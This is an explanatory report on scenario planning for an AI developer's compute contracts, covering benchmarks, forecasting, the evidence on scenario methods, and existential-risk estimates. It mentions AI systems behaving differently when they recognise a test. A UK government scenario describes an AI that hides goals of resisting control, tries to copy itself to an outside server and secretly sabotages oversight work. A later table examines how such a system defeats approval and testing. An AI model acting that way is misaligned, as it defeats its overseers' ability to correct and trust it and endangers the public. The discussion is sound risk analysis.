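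The timing rule applies to governments too. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to legislate and set up. A government can wait for job losses before it spends money on them, but it has to have the system for paying out that money ready beforehand.

The RAND team warns against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people tend to dispute what they mean once a system reaches them. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to structure regular assessments instead of committing to a response beforehand.

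That caution suits a government better than it suits the developer, whose reservation lapses if the board is still debating on the notice date. A reasonable compromise is to act by default. When revenue reaches the trigger, managers prepare the notice and send it unless the board votes within two weeks to stop them. This lets the board respond to something the planners didn't foresee without losing the option through delay.

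### When a benchmark stops being useful

Planners often choose AI benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores, as warning signs because the scores are free and published often. But once the leading systems approach a test's maximum score, which researchers call saturation, their scores will be about the same in every scenario, and planners can no longer use them to tell the scenarios apart.

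MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles intended to defeat memorisation, replaced an earlier, easier test. By 20 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on it and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 roughly 70%.

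The RAND review reports those scores in one chapter, but its table of indicators still describes leading models as well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. The top FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September. A planner who chose FrontierMath as a signpost early in 2026, with a score of 80% as the trigger warning of fast growth before 2029, would have seen the trigger met that year but learned little about customers.

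Scores can also rise without a matching improvement in ability. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Developers have an incentive to optimise for any test that investors watch, and some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. The review recommends using private question sets and tests that add new questions every month, and relying on several imperfect signals instead of one.

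Measures without a ceiling are safer for the developer. Revenue and chip prices have no ceiling, and in principle neither does the length of tasks agents complete, although somebody has to write and time tasks that last for weeks. If the planners use a benchmark, they should name its replacement in advance and switch when the leading score passes, say, 70%. Metaculus (2026) argues that its benchmark, which scores AI systems on forecasts of real events, avoids saturation because the questions can keep getting harder. Systems also can't memorise the answers, because the events haven't happened yet.

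### Attaching forecasting questions to scenarios

A forecast can also serve as a signpost. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Because scenarios are too broad to score and forecasting questions are too narrow to guide a strategy, the article suggests giving each scenario a cluster of short-range questions, each precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant.

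Its example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding". Questions for the "triumphant" scenario included whether China would control Taiping Island, which Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer would show which scenario China was heading towards, but if the forecasts for a varied set of questions all moved in the same direction, officials would have reason to revise their strategy.

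This helps with the timing problem because a forecast can change before the event happens. The licensing law in scenario 2 would come too late for the developer's notice date. But if forecasters raised the chance of such a law by the end of 2028 from 5% to 30% during 2027, the board could take that into account in December. The questions need to be short-range because, according to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing when the event is three to five years away.

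Planners still have to find questions whose answers matter. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee then named events that were at least 10% likely by a nearer date, such as 2030, and would greatly change that estimate. The interviewee chose the best of these events, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, with an updated probability on each branch.

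The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. They measured a question's informativeness by how far its answer should shift a forecaster's belief, on average, as a share of the shift from learning the final outcome itself. Let U be the final outcome and c the event in the question:

informativeness = [P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))] ÷ H(P(U))

Here D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p, and H measures the forecaster's initial uncertainty:

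D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster saw a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The forecaster would have raised the extinction estimate to 10% if this happened and lowered it to about 0.05% if it didn't.

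- If the event happens, D is 0.3666. Multiplied by 0.005, that gives 0.00183.
- If it does not happen, D is 0.00015. Multiplied by 0.995, that gives 0.00015.
- The total is 0.00198. The initial uncertainty, H, is 0.00791, so the question scores 25%.

The score is high because half of this forecaster's total risk comes from cases where one unlikely event happens (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). By contrast, superforecasters gave a 43% chance that AI would pass a well-known version of the Turing test before 2030, but the answer would barely have changed their estimate of extinction risk, so that question scored 0.27% on average.

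Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Only eight superforecasters made the comparison, so the evidence is thin. The question about shutting people out had the highest average score for 2030, at 3.55%, largely because of the one forecaster in the worked case. Three of the others would not have changed their estimates. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened four of the most informative questions to the public.

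The absence of warning signs is also evidence. When superforecasters considered four of the top questions together, they said they would be 10.7 times as worried if all four events happened and 0.3 times as worried if none did.

A compute buyer could use the interviews almost unchanged, with "customers fill more than 5 GW in 2029" as the final outcome. But the informativeness score measures changes in belief, so a question can score well without affecting what the board should do. Suppose customers have an 80% chance of filling a reserved gigawatt, and the answer to some question would move that to 70% or 90%. The board would take up the gigawatt either way, because both figures are above 60%. The planners should first discard questions that can't change the decision or will resolve after the notice date, and then rank the rest.

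### Cheaper forecasts and more frequent reviews

Until recently, keeping dozens of forecasts up to date was too expensive and slow for most planners. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour.

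The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September, and another came second.

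In the newest comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. The gap had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems still vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

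Some dispute that language models now forecast as well as superforecasters. The July comparison relied on superforecasts last collected in 2024. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, though it calls the sample small. *The copier line* finds that none of 527 forecasters on the Institute's benchmark demonstrably beat the market price supplied with the question. That is a more serious concern for the developer, because its questions about its own customers and suppliers have no market price to start from.

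AI systems are also weaker at the conditional questions that trees depend on. Astral Codex Ten reports that they did significantly worse on these in a test about a year earlier, and that experts still think top superforecasters are better. The developer could therefore ask people to estimate how much each event would change the outlook, and use AI systems to update the probability of each event.

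Even if those updates are weekly, the board shouldn't reconsider the contract every week. If a signpost has a 2% chance of crossing its trigger by accident at each check, four independent checks a year give about an 8% chance of at least one false alarm, and 52 give about 65%. Two crossings in a row are a better reason to call a meeting than one. The board can hold its regular reviews in February, May, August and November 2027, after each quarter's accounts, with an extra one in June for the actions that take longest. In December it decides how many gigawatts to take up.

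## Whether scenario planning improves decisions

By the time the developer's board decides in December 2027 how many gigawatts to take up, its planners will have spent a year or more on scenarios, signposts and reviews. That work might widen the range of futures the directors consider, make them less overconfident, lead them to a better choice, or leave the company with a better result. These are separate claims, though people who recommend the method often merge them. A director can think of a price war for the first time and still sign the wrong contract, and a board that chooses well can still lose money because its supplier goes bankrupt.

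Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* that most writing on scenario planning explains how to use it and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. The few experiments support some of the four claims much better than others.

### A wider range of futures

Scenario planners usually ask for futures that are "plausible" because they think the word "probable" ties people to the past. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this belief in a controlled experiment on the step where planners choose the two ends of an axis. During the coronavirus pandemic, some participants gave high and low values for outcomes such as British deaths from further waves of the virus, and others did the same for the British housing market. The researchers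 asked each group for extreme values that were either probable, plausible or surprising.

The "plausible" values were no more extreme than the "probable" ones, and a follow-up showed that people understood the two words in much the same way. Only the word "surprising" produced more extreme values. The developer's planners may therefore have given little more than a probable range when they set demand at 3 GW and 8 GW. They could also ask what level of demand would surprise them. An answer of 20 GW would not change the decision, because option B is the best contract whenever demand exceeds 5 GW. An answer of 0.5 GW would show the board that even the smallest contract could lose $10 billion.

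The experiment doesn't show that the more extreme values were more accurate or led anyone to a better decision.

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reported on three one-day workshops they ran for American transport agencies. Company heads, transport managers and government planners judged real investments, such as highways and ports, over a 30-year horizon. Each expert first worked through one scenario and then heard how the investments fared in the others.

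At the second workshop, held for a seaport, 71% of the experts' judgments changed after a single scenario. Of the changed judgments about investments that the group considered useful in its scenario, 63% became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgments. Of those about investments the group considered wasteful, 69% became less favourable. Scenarios can evidently change experts' judgments, but the same people had just voted on which investments were useful, so part of the result reflects consistency with their own votes. The result also suggests that a director who reads only one scenario will come to favour the investments that suit it.

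The experts who began completely certain changed 37% of their judgments, while the rest changed 76%. Some of that difference comes from the scale, because a person who is already certain can't become more certain.

### Confidence and overconfidence

The claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence goes back to Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). In two of its experiments, business students chose strategic issues and forecast related figures, such as market share or profit margin, giving a range around each best guess. Their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. Schoemaker suggested that the conjunction fallacy, which makes detailed stories seem more likely, weakens people's excessive faith in a single forecast. But the experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

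In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not reduce that confidence.

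The two results may be compatible, because a range and a confidence rating measure different things. A planner who widens a demand forecast from "3 to 4 GW" to "1 to 8 GW" expresses more uncertainty about demand, but can reasonably be more confident that demand will fall within the new range. Kuhn and Sniezek measured the two separately and found that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were, even though people were as confident after conflicting scenarios as after a single one.

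Phadnis and colleagues found no overall effect on confidence. At the seaport, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it, although more than two-thirds of their individual judgments changed. Confidence rose in some cases and fell in others.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts against Schoemaker's 1993 result. Schoemaker objected that the two studies used different procedures. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) defend their statement that the workshops "did not replicate" his result, and reply that the 1993 paper should have described its procedure in enough detail for readers to compare the two. Both sides want more experiments.

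Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been overconfident. Checking whether they were requires comparing their judgments with what happened.

### Tetlock's experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long-running study of how well experts forecast political and economic events, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how working through scenarios affected their forecasts. According to Econlib (2006), some of the experts worked through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the separate outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

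Tetlock divides forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes usually forecast better. But Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that in a scenario exercise, foxes took the scenarios seriously and became less accurate, while hedgehogs dismissed them as far-fetched and their accuracy didn't change. Planners would want to invite foxes who specialise in the country concerned, but the exercise reduced those foxes' accuracy the most.

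Tetlock's explanation is that a detailed story makes it hard to keep other possibilities in mind. A story in which Quebec leaves and Alberta considers joining the United States is easier to picture than the vague idea that "Canada breaks up." An expert who pictures several such futures in turn may raise the probability of each one without lowering the others to compensate.

A compute buyer could make an expensive mistake this way. Suppose a director reads the developer's four stories and gives them probabilities of 55%, 45%, 35% and 23%, which add up to 158%. Option C always beats option B on average when scenario 1 is less than 50% likely, so at 55% the director might think B is worth considering. Dividing every figure by 1.58 lowers scenario 1 to about 35%, where C is clearly better. This corrects the total, but it can't undo the whole effect if the most vivid story's probability was inflated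 the most.

Practitioners in the Shell tradition reply that scenarios were never meant to produce probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues add that forecasting tools "close" the future by limiting it to outcomes people have already listed, which leaves planners vulnerable to surprises. They also argue that decades of demand, including from governments, suggest scenario planning is more than a fad. Another possible reply is that companies such as Shell use scenarios continually, which may affect people differently from a single exercise.

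Leaving out probabilities hides overestimates but doesn't correct them. Directors who have come to believe that every vivid future is likely may still spend too much protecting the company against each one. Decades of demand for scenario planning are weak evidence that it improves decisions, because customers rarely find out what they would have decided without it. Still, Tetlock measured experts' forecasts rather than their choices, and his results don't mean scenarios are useless. He and Scoblic later proposed that planners combine scenarios with precise forecasting questions.

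### Better choices

Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a loss instead of a gain. The developer's option A in scenario 1, for example, could be described as a $20 billion profit or as a missed opportunity to earn $40 billion more. Scenario planning also improved the quality of the students' decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated that quality themselves, so this result may partly measure how satisfied they felt.

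*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a multi-round business simulation with a known winning strategy. Players had to abandon their original strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and, as a result, to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had worked very well.

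This is probably the best evidence that scenarios can improve a choice, but the game rewarded switching strategies, so it can't show whether the same exercise would lead people to abandon a strategy they should have kept. The effect was weaker on the most successful players, so an AI developer that has done well by buying compute early, or cautiously, may be the hardest to persuade that conditions have changed.

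In their third workshop, Phadnis and colleagues tested whether scenarios change how people choose to invest. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts recommended one of four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, before and after seeing several scenarios.

| Strategy | Share of recommendations before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 1: commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
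| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 23% |
| 4: set money aside for the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift is large, but there was no control group, and the experts read in the questionnaire how flexible each strategy was. The statistical test also treated the recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so it overstates how certain the result is.

A flexible choice is not always better. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, the developer should pay no more than $3.2 billion per GW-year to reserve capacity. If scenarios make directors favour flexibility at any price, the board could overpay for option C. The planners should calculate this maximum price before the directors read the scenarios.

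Outside experiments, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario about a deregulated, global market with convincing managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops. The article also calls evidence of the method's effect on executives' judgment "almost nonexistent". There is no way to test whether UPS would have invested without the scenario.

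Companies that use scenarios because regulators or investors expect it may get even less from them. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most gave few details of how they built or used the scenarios, and only some showed concrete changes to their investments, business models or risk management. A company might change a decision without reporting it, but the researchers concluded that many were using scenarios only as a formality.

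### Better results

Only one study cited by Phadnis and colleagues links scenario planning to company performance. That study, by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001), found that companies using scenario planning grew faster, were more profitable and earned higher returns on capital. But it compared existing companies and was not an experiment, so the companies' success could instead explain their use of scenario planning, as successful companies may have more time and money for it.

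Companies that use scenarios can look far more successful than those that don't, even if scenarios have no effect, because strong companies may be more likely to use them. Suppose half of all companies are strong and half are weak, and that 60% of the strong ones use scenarios but only 20% of the weak ones do. Then 75% of the users are strong, compared with 33% of the non-users.

Researchers could test scenario planning by choosing at random which companies use it, but they would need many comparable decisions. If it raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 50% to 60%, a valuable improvement, detecting the change by the usual statistical standards would take nearly 400 decisions with scenarios and about as many without. A company may choose its main compute contracts only once every few years, and no two purchases face the same market. Companies also rarely publish how they plan,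 and each consultant runs the process differently.

Reports of successful scenario planning often come from people who helped produce the success. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they show neither the method's limits nor how it works, and recommends that researchers study failures instead. The European Environment Agency gathered 52 evaluations of scenario planning and still found a shortage of research on how scenarios influence policy.

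Even a well-documented case, such as NASA's Johnson Space Center, can be hard to judge. Chermack and colleagues recount that after a new director asked for a long-term strategy in 2005, the centre's planners wrote three scenarios for the next twenty years. One gave the centre a new role, connecting NASA with private companies and other countries. Many of the centre's leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own. The centre later moved towards the role they had rejected, forming alliances and working with industry.

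The scenarios may have prepared people for that change, as the study argues. But NASA might have worked with private companies without the scenarios once those companies could carry astronauts. A researcher with more than 30 years at NASA led the study, so it had unusual access but lacked an outsider's detachment.

Chermack and colleagues nevertheless refer to the method's "proven advantages", citing Schoemaker's 1993 paper and a 2023 *Futures* article by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette that reviews earlier reviews. A review of reviews can be no stronger than the original studies. "Proven" is too strong, because the experiments described here support only a narrower claim, that scenarios can change people's judgments and sometimes help them abandon a failing strategy.

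### The UK's 2023 scenarios, three years later

A set of scenarios can be judged by whether it covered what happened and whether it changed a decision. This is fairer than scoring it as a forecast, because the set makes no single prediction. The British government's AI scenarios are a useful case because the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed them in 2023 and rewrote them in June 2026.

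GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes five futures. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release powerful but erratic open models, which anyone can use and modify. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies use capable but narrow systems to automate jobs, and the public reacts angrily. "AI 'Wild West'" has many moderately capable systems, some run by authoritarian states and some built for crime. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", very general systems spread so fast that nobody can test them fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many expected and investors look elsewhere.

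The table compares the main assumptions with what the Government Office for Science reported in June 2026 and with later events.

| Subject | The 2023 set | By late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | One scenario has only modest gains by 2030 | The length of software task that AI completes half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | Overtaken |
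| Disappointed investors | Part of the same scenario | The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025 | Wrong so far, but possible before 2030 |
| Automation of work | Narrow systems do it in one scenario | General-purpose models have transformed software development | Partly overtaken |
| Control of the best models | A few large companies dominate for the next few years | They still do, and the rewrite expects this to continue towards 2030 | Held |
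| Open models | Highly capable ones could emerge | The Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained system in January 2025, and China now leads in open models | Held |
| Geopolitics | A critical uncertainty, with advice to strengthen international collaboration | American policy has moved from safety towards growth, and competition with China has increased | Uncertainty covered, advice harder to follow |

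The largest error was about capability. The task-length figures imply a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months, although they cover only software tasks, at a modest standard of reliability. The 2023 text also described leading models' planning and reasoning as limited, but by the time of the rewrite, AI agents could work through many-step problems and carry out long tasks with little human help.

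GO-Science had warned that parts of the set might soon become dated, and said it had worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The document is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's release. The rewrite should age better because it describes capability by what people can still do better than AI in 2030, rather than by the features of particular models.

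The set did well on access and geopolitics, but those were easier tests. A set that spans both ends of five uncertainties will cover most of what could happen, including outcomes nobody considered likely. Such coverage is evidence of foresight only if the set could have missed what happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues came closer to a fair test with their scenario program, because anyone can calculate how rarely a random choice of countries would have included the same three wars.

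The 2023 set deliberately left out mostly benign futures, although GO-Science considered a more positive one plausible. When researchers showed the five scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities. That may reflect how people think about AI, but it may also be because they had just read about five futures full of problems.

There is less evidence on decisions. The Government Office for Science, assessing its own scenarios, says that departments have used them widely to stress-test policies and explore AI's effects, and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. Neither the foreword nor the introduction to the rewrite names a policy that changed as a result.

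Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists steps the office now wants departments to take, such as testing a plan against each scenario and deciding what to measure to see which future is approaching. Departments doing this could easily collect better evidence by recording their preferred policy, and the reasons for it, before and after officials read the scenarios. A change in the reasons would be some evidence that the scenarios had an effect, even if the policy stayed the same.

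The developer's board could do the same with almost no extra work. Before seeing the scenarios, each director would record a preferred contract, a probability of fast growth in demand and the highest reservation fee worth paying. Half the directors would then read the scenarios while the other half read an ordinary forecast based on the same facts, and everyone would answer again before the two groups exchanged papers. One board is far too small to settle whether the method works, but pooled records from a few dozen companies would give researchers a comparison that the field has lacked since Schoemaker's first experiments.

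## What scenarios can and cannot say about AI risk

Planners can use scenarios to try out a safety measure on paper before the danger exists. The UK's 2026 set is useful for this because in one of its five scenarios, "Take-Off", people lose control of AI without noticing.

In a scenario from the Government Office for Science, the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost every mental task from 2029. A partnership between the US government and US companies controls them, China is close behind, and both sides neglect safety as they race. During training, the leading system acquired goals that include resisting human control, and its developers never noticed. Each incident looks isolated, each fix appears to work, and nobody can follow the system's reasoning closely enough to check. A leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the people in charge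 dismiss such concerns. By 2030 it controls critical services and secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom.

### Trying out safety measures

The table applies four common measures to Take-Off and two other scenarios from the set, and its verdicts are illustrative. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and people give AI little autonomy. In "Open Frontier", anyone can download models nearly as good as the best, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

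| Measure | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every important action | Works, because people still understand the tasks | Does nothing about criminals, who won't ask | Fails, because people approve advice they barely understand |
| Only trusted users get the strongest models | Helps a little | Fails, because free models are nearly as strong | Hinders terrorists, but the system itself is the main danger |
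| Experts test models before release | Catches most faults | Misses models released abroad | Fails if the system hides its goals |
| Hospitals, banks and power grids can run without AI | Limits damage from errors | Limits damage from cyberattacks | Limits the system's power, if the backups exist before 2029 |

Only the last measure helps in all three. Its users also have the most reason to drop it, because keeping spare staff and old procedures is expensive and looks wasteful until something goes wrong.

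Human approval and testing fail in Take-Off because they rely on people understanding the system or on the system behaving honestly. Planners can look for the same weakness in any plan by marking each step that works only if an AI system follows its instructions. A developer that uses AI to do its safety research or build its next models has such a step. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that its models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The Government Office for Science suggests a similar exercise, in which officials ask what they would do if agreed safety checks failed because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system in all its uses.

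Planners can also use scenarios to work out how late a response can start. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and another year to hire and equip its testers. To have them working by January 2029, it needed to see its warning sign by January 2026, almost a year ago. A planner who takes the Take-Off scenario seriously therefore has to start without a clear warning or rely on powers the government already has.

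Governments can use their existing powers quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But it acted only after the models were released. In the Take-Off scenario, a British regulator would start even later, because the American government uses each new system alone for months before giving close allies limited access.

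### Threat models and theories of victory

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis proposes judging AI strategies by two kinds of scenario. A threat model describes how an existential catastrophe (human extinction, permanent disempowerment or a lasting dystopia) could happen. A theory of victory describes how people could avoid one.

Planners can use a threat model by asking which of its steps a strategy would prevent. In the Take-Off scenario, the system acquires hidden goals, people dismiss the warnings, the system gains control of critical services, and it may then use that control to cause harm. A rule that keeps AI out of power grids could prevent the third step. A ban on free, downloadable models would prevent none of the steps, because the main developers have already stopped releasing such models.

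Katzke sees several problems with threat models. Nobody knows which of the plausible ones would lead to an irreversible outcome rather than a terrible but temporary one. Temporary disasters still matter, because they could weaken a society's ability to respond or frighten it into acting in time. The strategy that most reduces the risk from AI also may not be the best overall, since AI could help people deal with other threats to their survival.

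Theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to aim for one good outcome than to avoid many bad ones. Katzke suggests that they should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. The last condition is easy to overlook. If a strategy holds the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the yearly chance starts at 1% but halves every decade, the total chance over the century is about 18%. A two-year pause in AI development could therefore block a threat model for two years without leading to a theory of victory, unless people use the time to lower the later risk. Katzke accepts that buying time may still be the best first step.

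People can act on some theories of victory more than others. Governments can work towards strong international regulation in many different futures, but nobody can choose whether AI turns out to be easy to control, although that would also be a victory.

### What a company's scenarios leave out

The developer's planners chose their two axes because both could change which contract earns the most. They included a control problem only as a reason for data centres to stand idle, but data centres would keep running if people lost control of AI and didn't notice. On the developer's grid, Take-Off would probably belong in scenario 1, with fast growth in demand and light limits on AI. The profit and regret tables would not show that the company's most profitable future could be the worst one for everybody else.

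The same thing can happen in government. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios for its own planning. The original "Security" uncertainty includes whether AI will remain controllable, while the department's version is about whether governance can manage risk "without constraining competitiveness". The change is understandable, since a health department can't make AI controllable, and the department kept Take-Off as one of its three scenarios. But its staff could easily stop treating control as an open question.

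Anthropic's share prospectus discusses harm to the public at length, but mainly as a danger to the investment, which is what the law requires a prospectus to cover. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that an accident with any company's AI "could adversely affect our business". Zvi's commentary on the filing notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. An investor choosing between them therefore has no financial reason to consider that outcome, and neither does a board that compares contracts only by profit.

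A rough calculation can put the harm back. In scenario 1, the developer ends up with 6 GW under option C and 2 GW under option A, and C earns $28 billion a year more. Suppose the extra 4 GW makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and the board values that catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The added yearly chance p that cancels the gain is:

p = $28 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.028%

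If the extra capacity adds a risk of more than 0.028%, or about 1 in 3,600, the expected harm is greater than the extra profit. In scenarios 2 and 3, C earns less from each extra gigawatt, so an even smaller added risk per gigawatt would cancel its advantage. The board can't use the scenarios to judge whether the added risk exceeds 0.028%, because the planners built them from demand and limits and never estimated how much risk a gigawatt adds.

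### Objections to the calculation

The first problem is that $100 trillion is far too low a value for the loss of everyone's life. Divided among 8 billion people, it comes to $12,500 each. The answer changes in proportion to this value.

| Value placed on the catastrophe | Added yearly chance that cancels $28 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 0.28% |
| $100 trillion | 0.028% |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.0028% |
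| $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each person alive | 0.00035% |

People who also count future generations would use a much larger value. If the value were large enough, any risk that nobody can rule out would be sufficient to forbid the purchase, and the calculation would no longer help anyone choose between data centres.

Many people would object to setting any price. Nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction, and the people at risk never agreed to the risk. On this view, a company should refuse to exceed some level of risk however much it would earn. A participant in the sceptical group of a later Forecasting Research Institute study thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both are far too high. A fixed limit avoids valuing lives in dollars, but the board would still need to know whether the company's risk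 was over the limit.

The calculation also leaves out benefits. Customers may gain more from AI than they pay for it, and some of the extra compute, though perhaps only a small share, could make AI safer. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

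Finally, the added risk depends on what everyone else does. If a rival would otherwise run the same 4 GW, the developer's purchase may add almost no risk. If the purchase leads rivals to build more, it may add more risk than the 4 GW alone would.

These objections make the calculation a poor guide to how much the developer should buy. It is still worth showing to the board, because a risk far too small to measure could outweigh the whole gain.

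### How far experts disagree about extinction

The best-known attempt to estimate the total risk is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent five months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute and gives the median answers of the superforecasters and the AI specialists. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left, and catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

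| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', which could change the developer's choice. Suppose the extra 4 GW is about 2% of the world's compute in 2029 and adds 2% of the total risk. If the board values each life at $1 million, a total risk of 0.00035% ÷ 2%, or about 0.018% a year, would cancel the profit. Spread evenly to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.04% a year and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.005%. In scenario 1, the board should therefore prefer A if it uses the experts' figure and C if it uses the superforecasters'.

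The comparison is fragile because the experts expected very little of the risk to come before 2030, and because 4 GW run carelessly could be more dangerous than 40 GW run well. But the comparison does show that the board can't avoid the dispute by saying that both estimates are small.

It is hard to know which group to trust. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they may not be typical. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report's finding that about 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has a strong interest in such risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a survey of the public for the same project, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The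 effect is probably weaker among people used to probabilities, but nobody on that page could say by how much.

No one can score the long-range forecasts yet either, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100, 0.24% among the experts and 0.088% among the superforecasters. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they predicted one another's answers well, which may only mean that they know one another's views.

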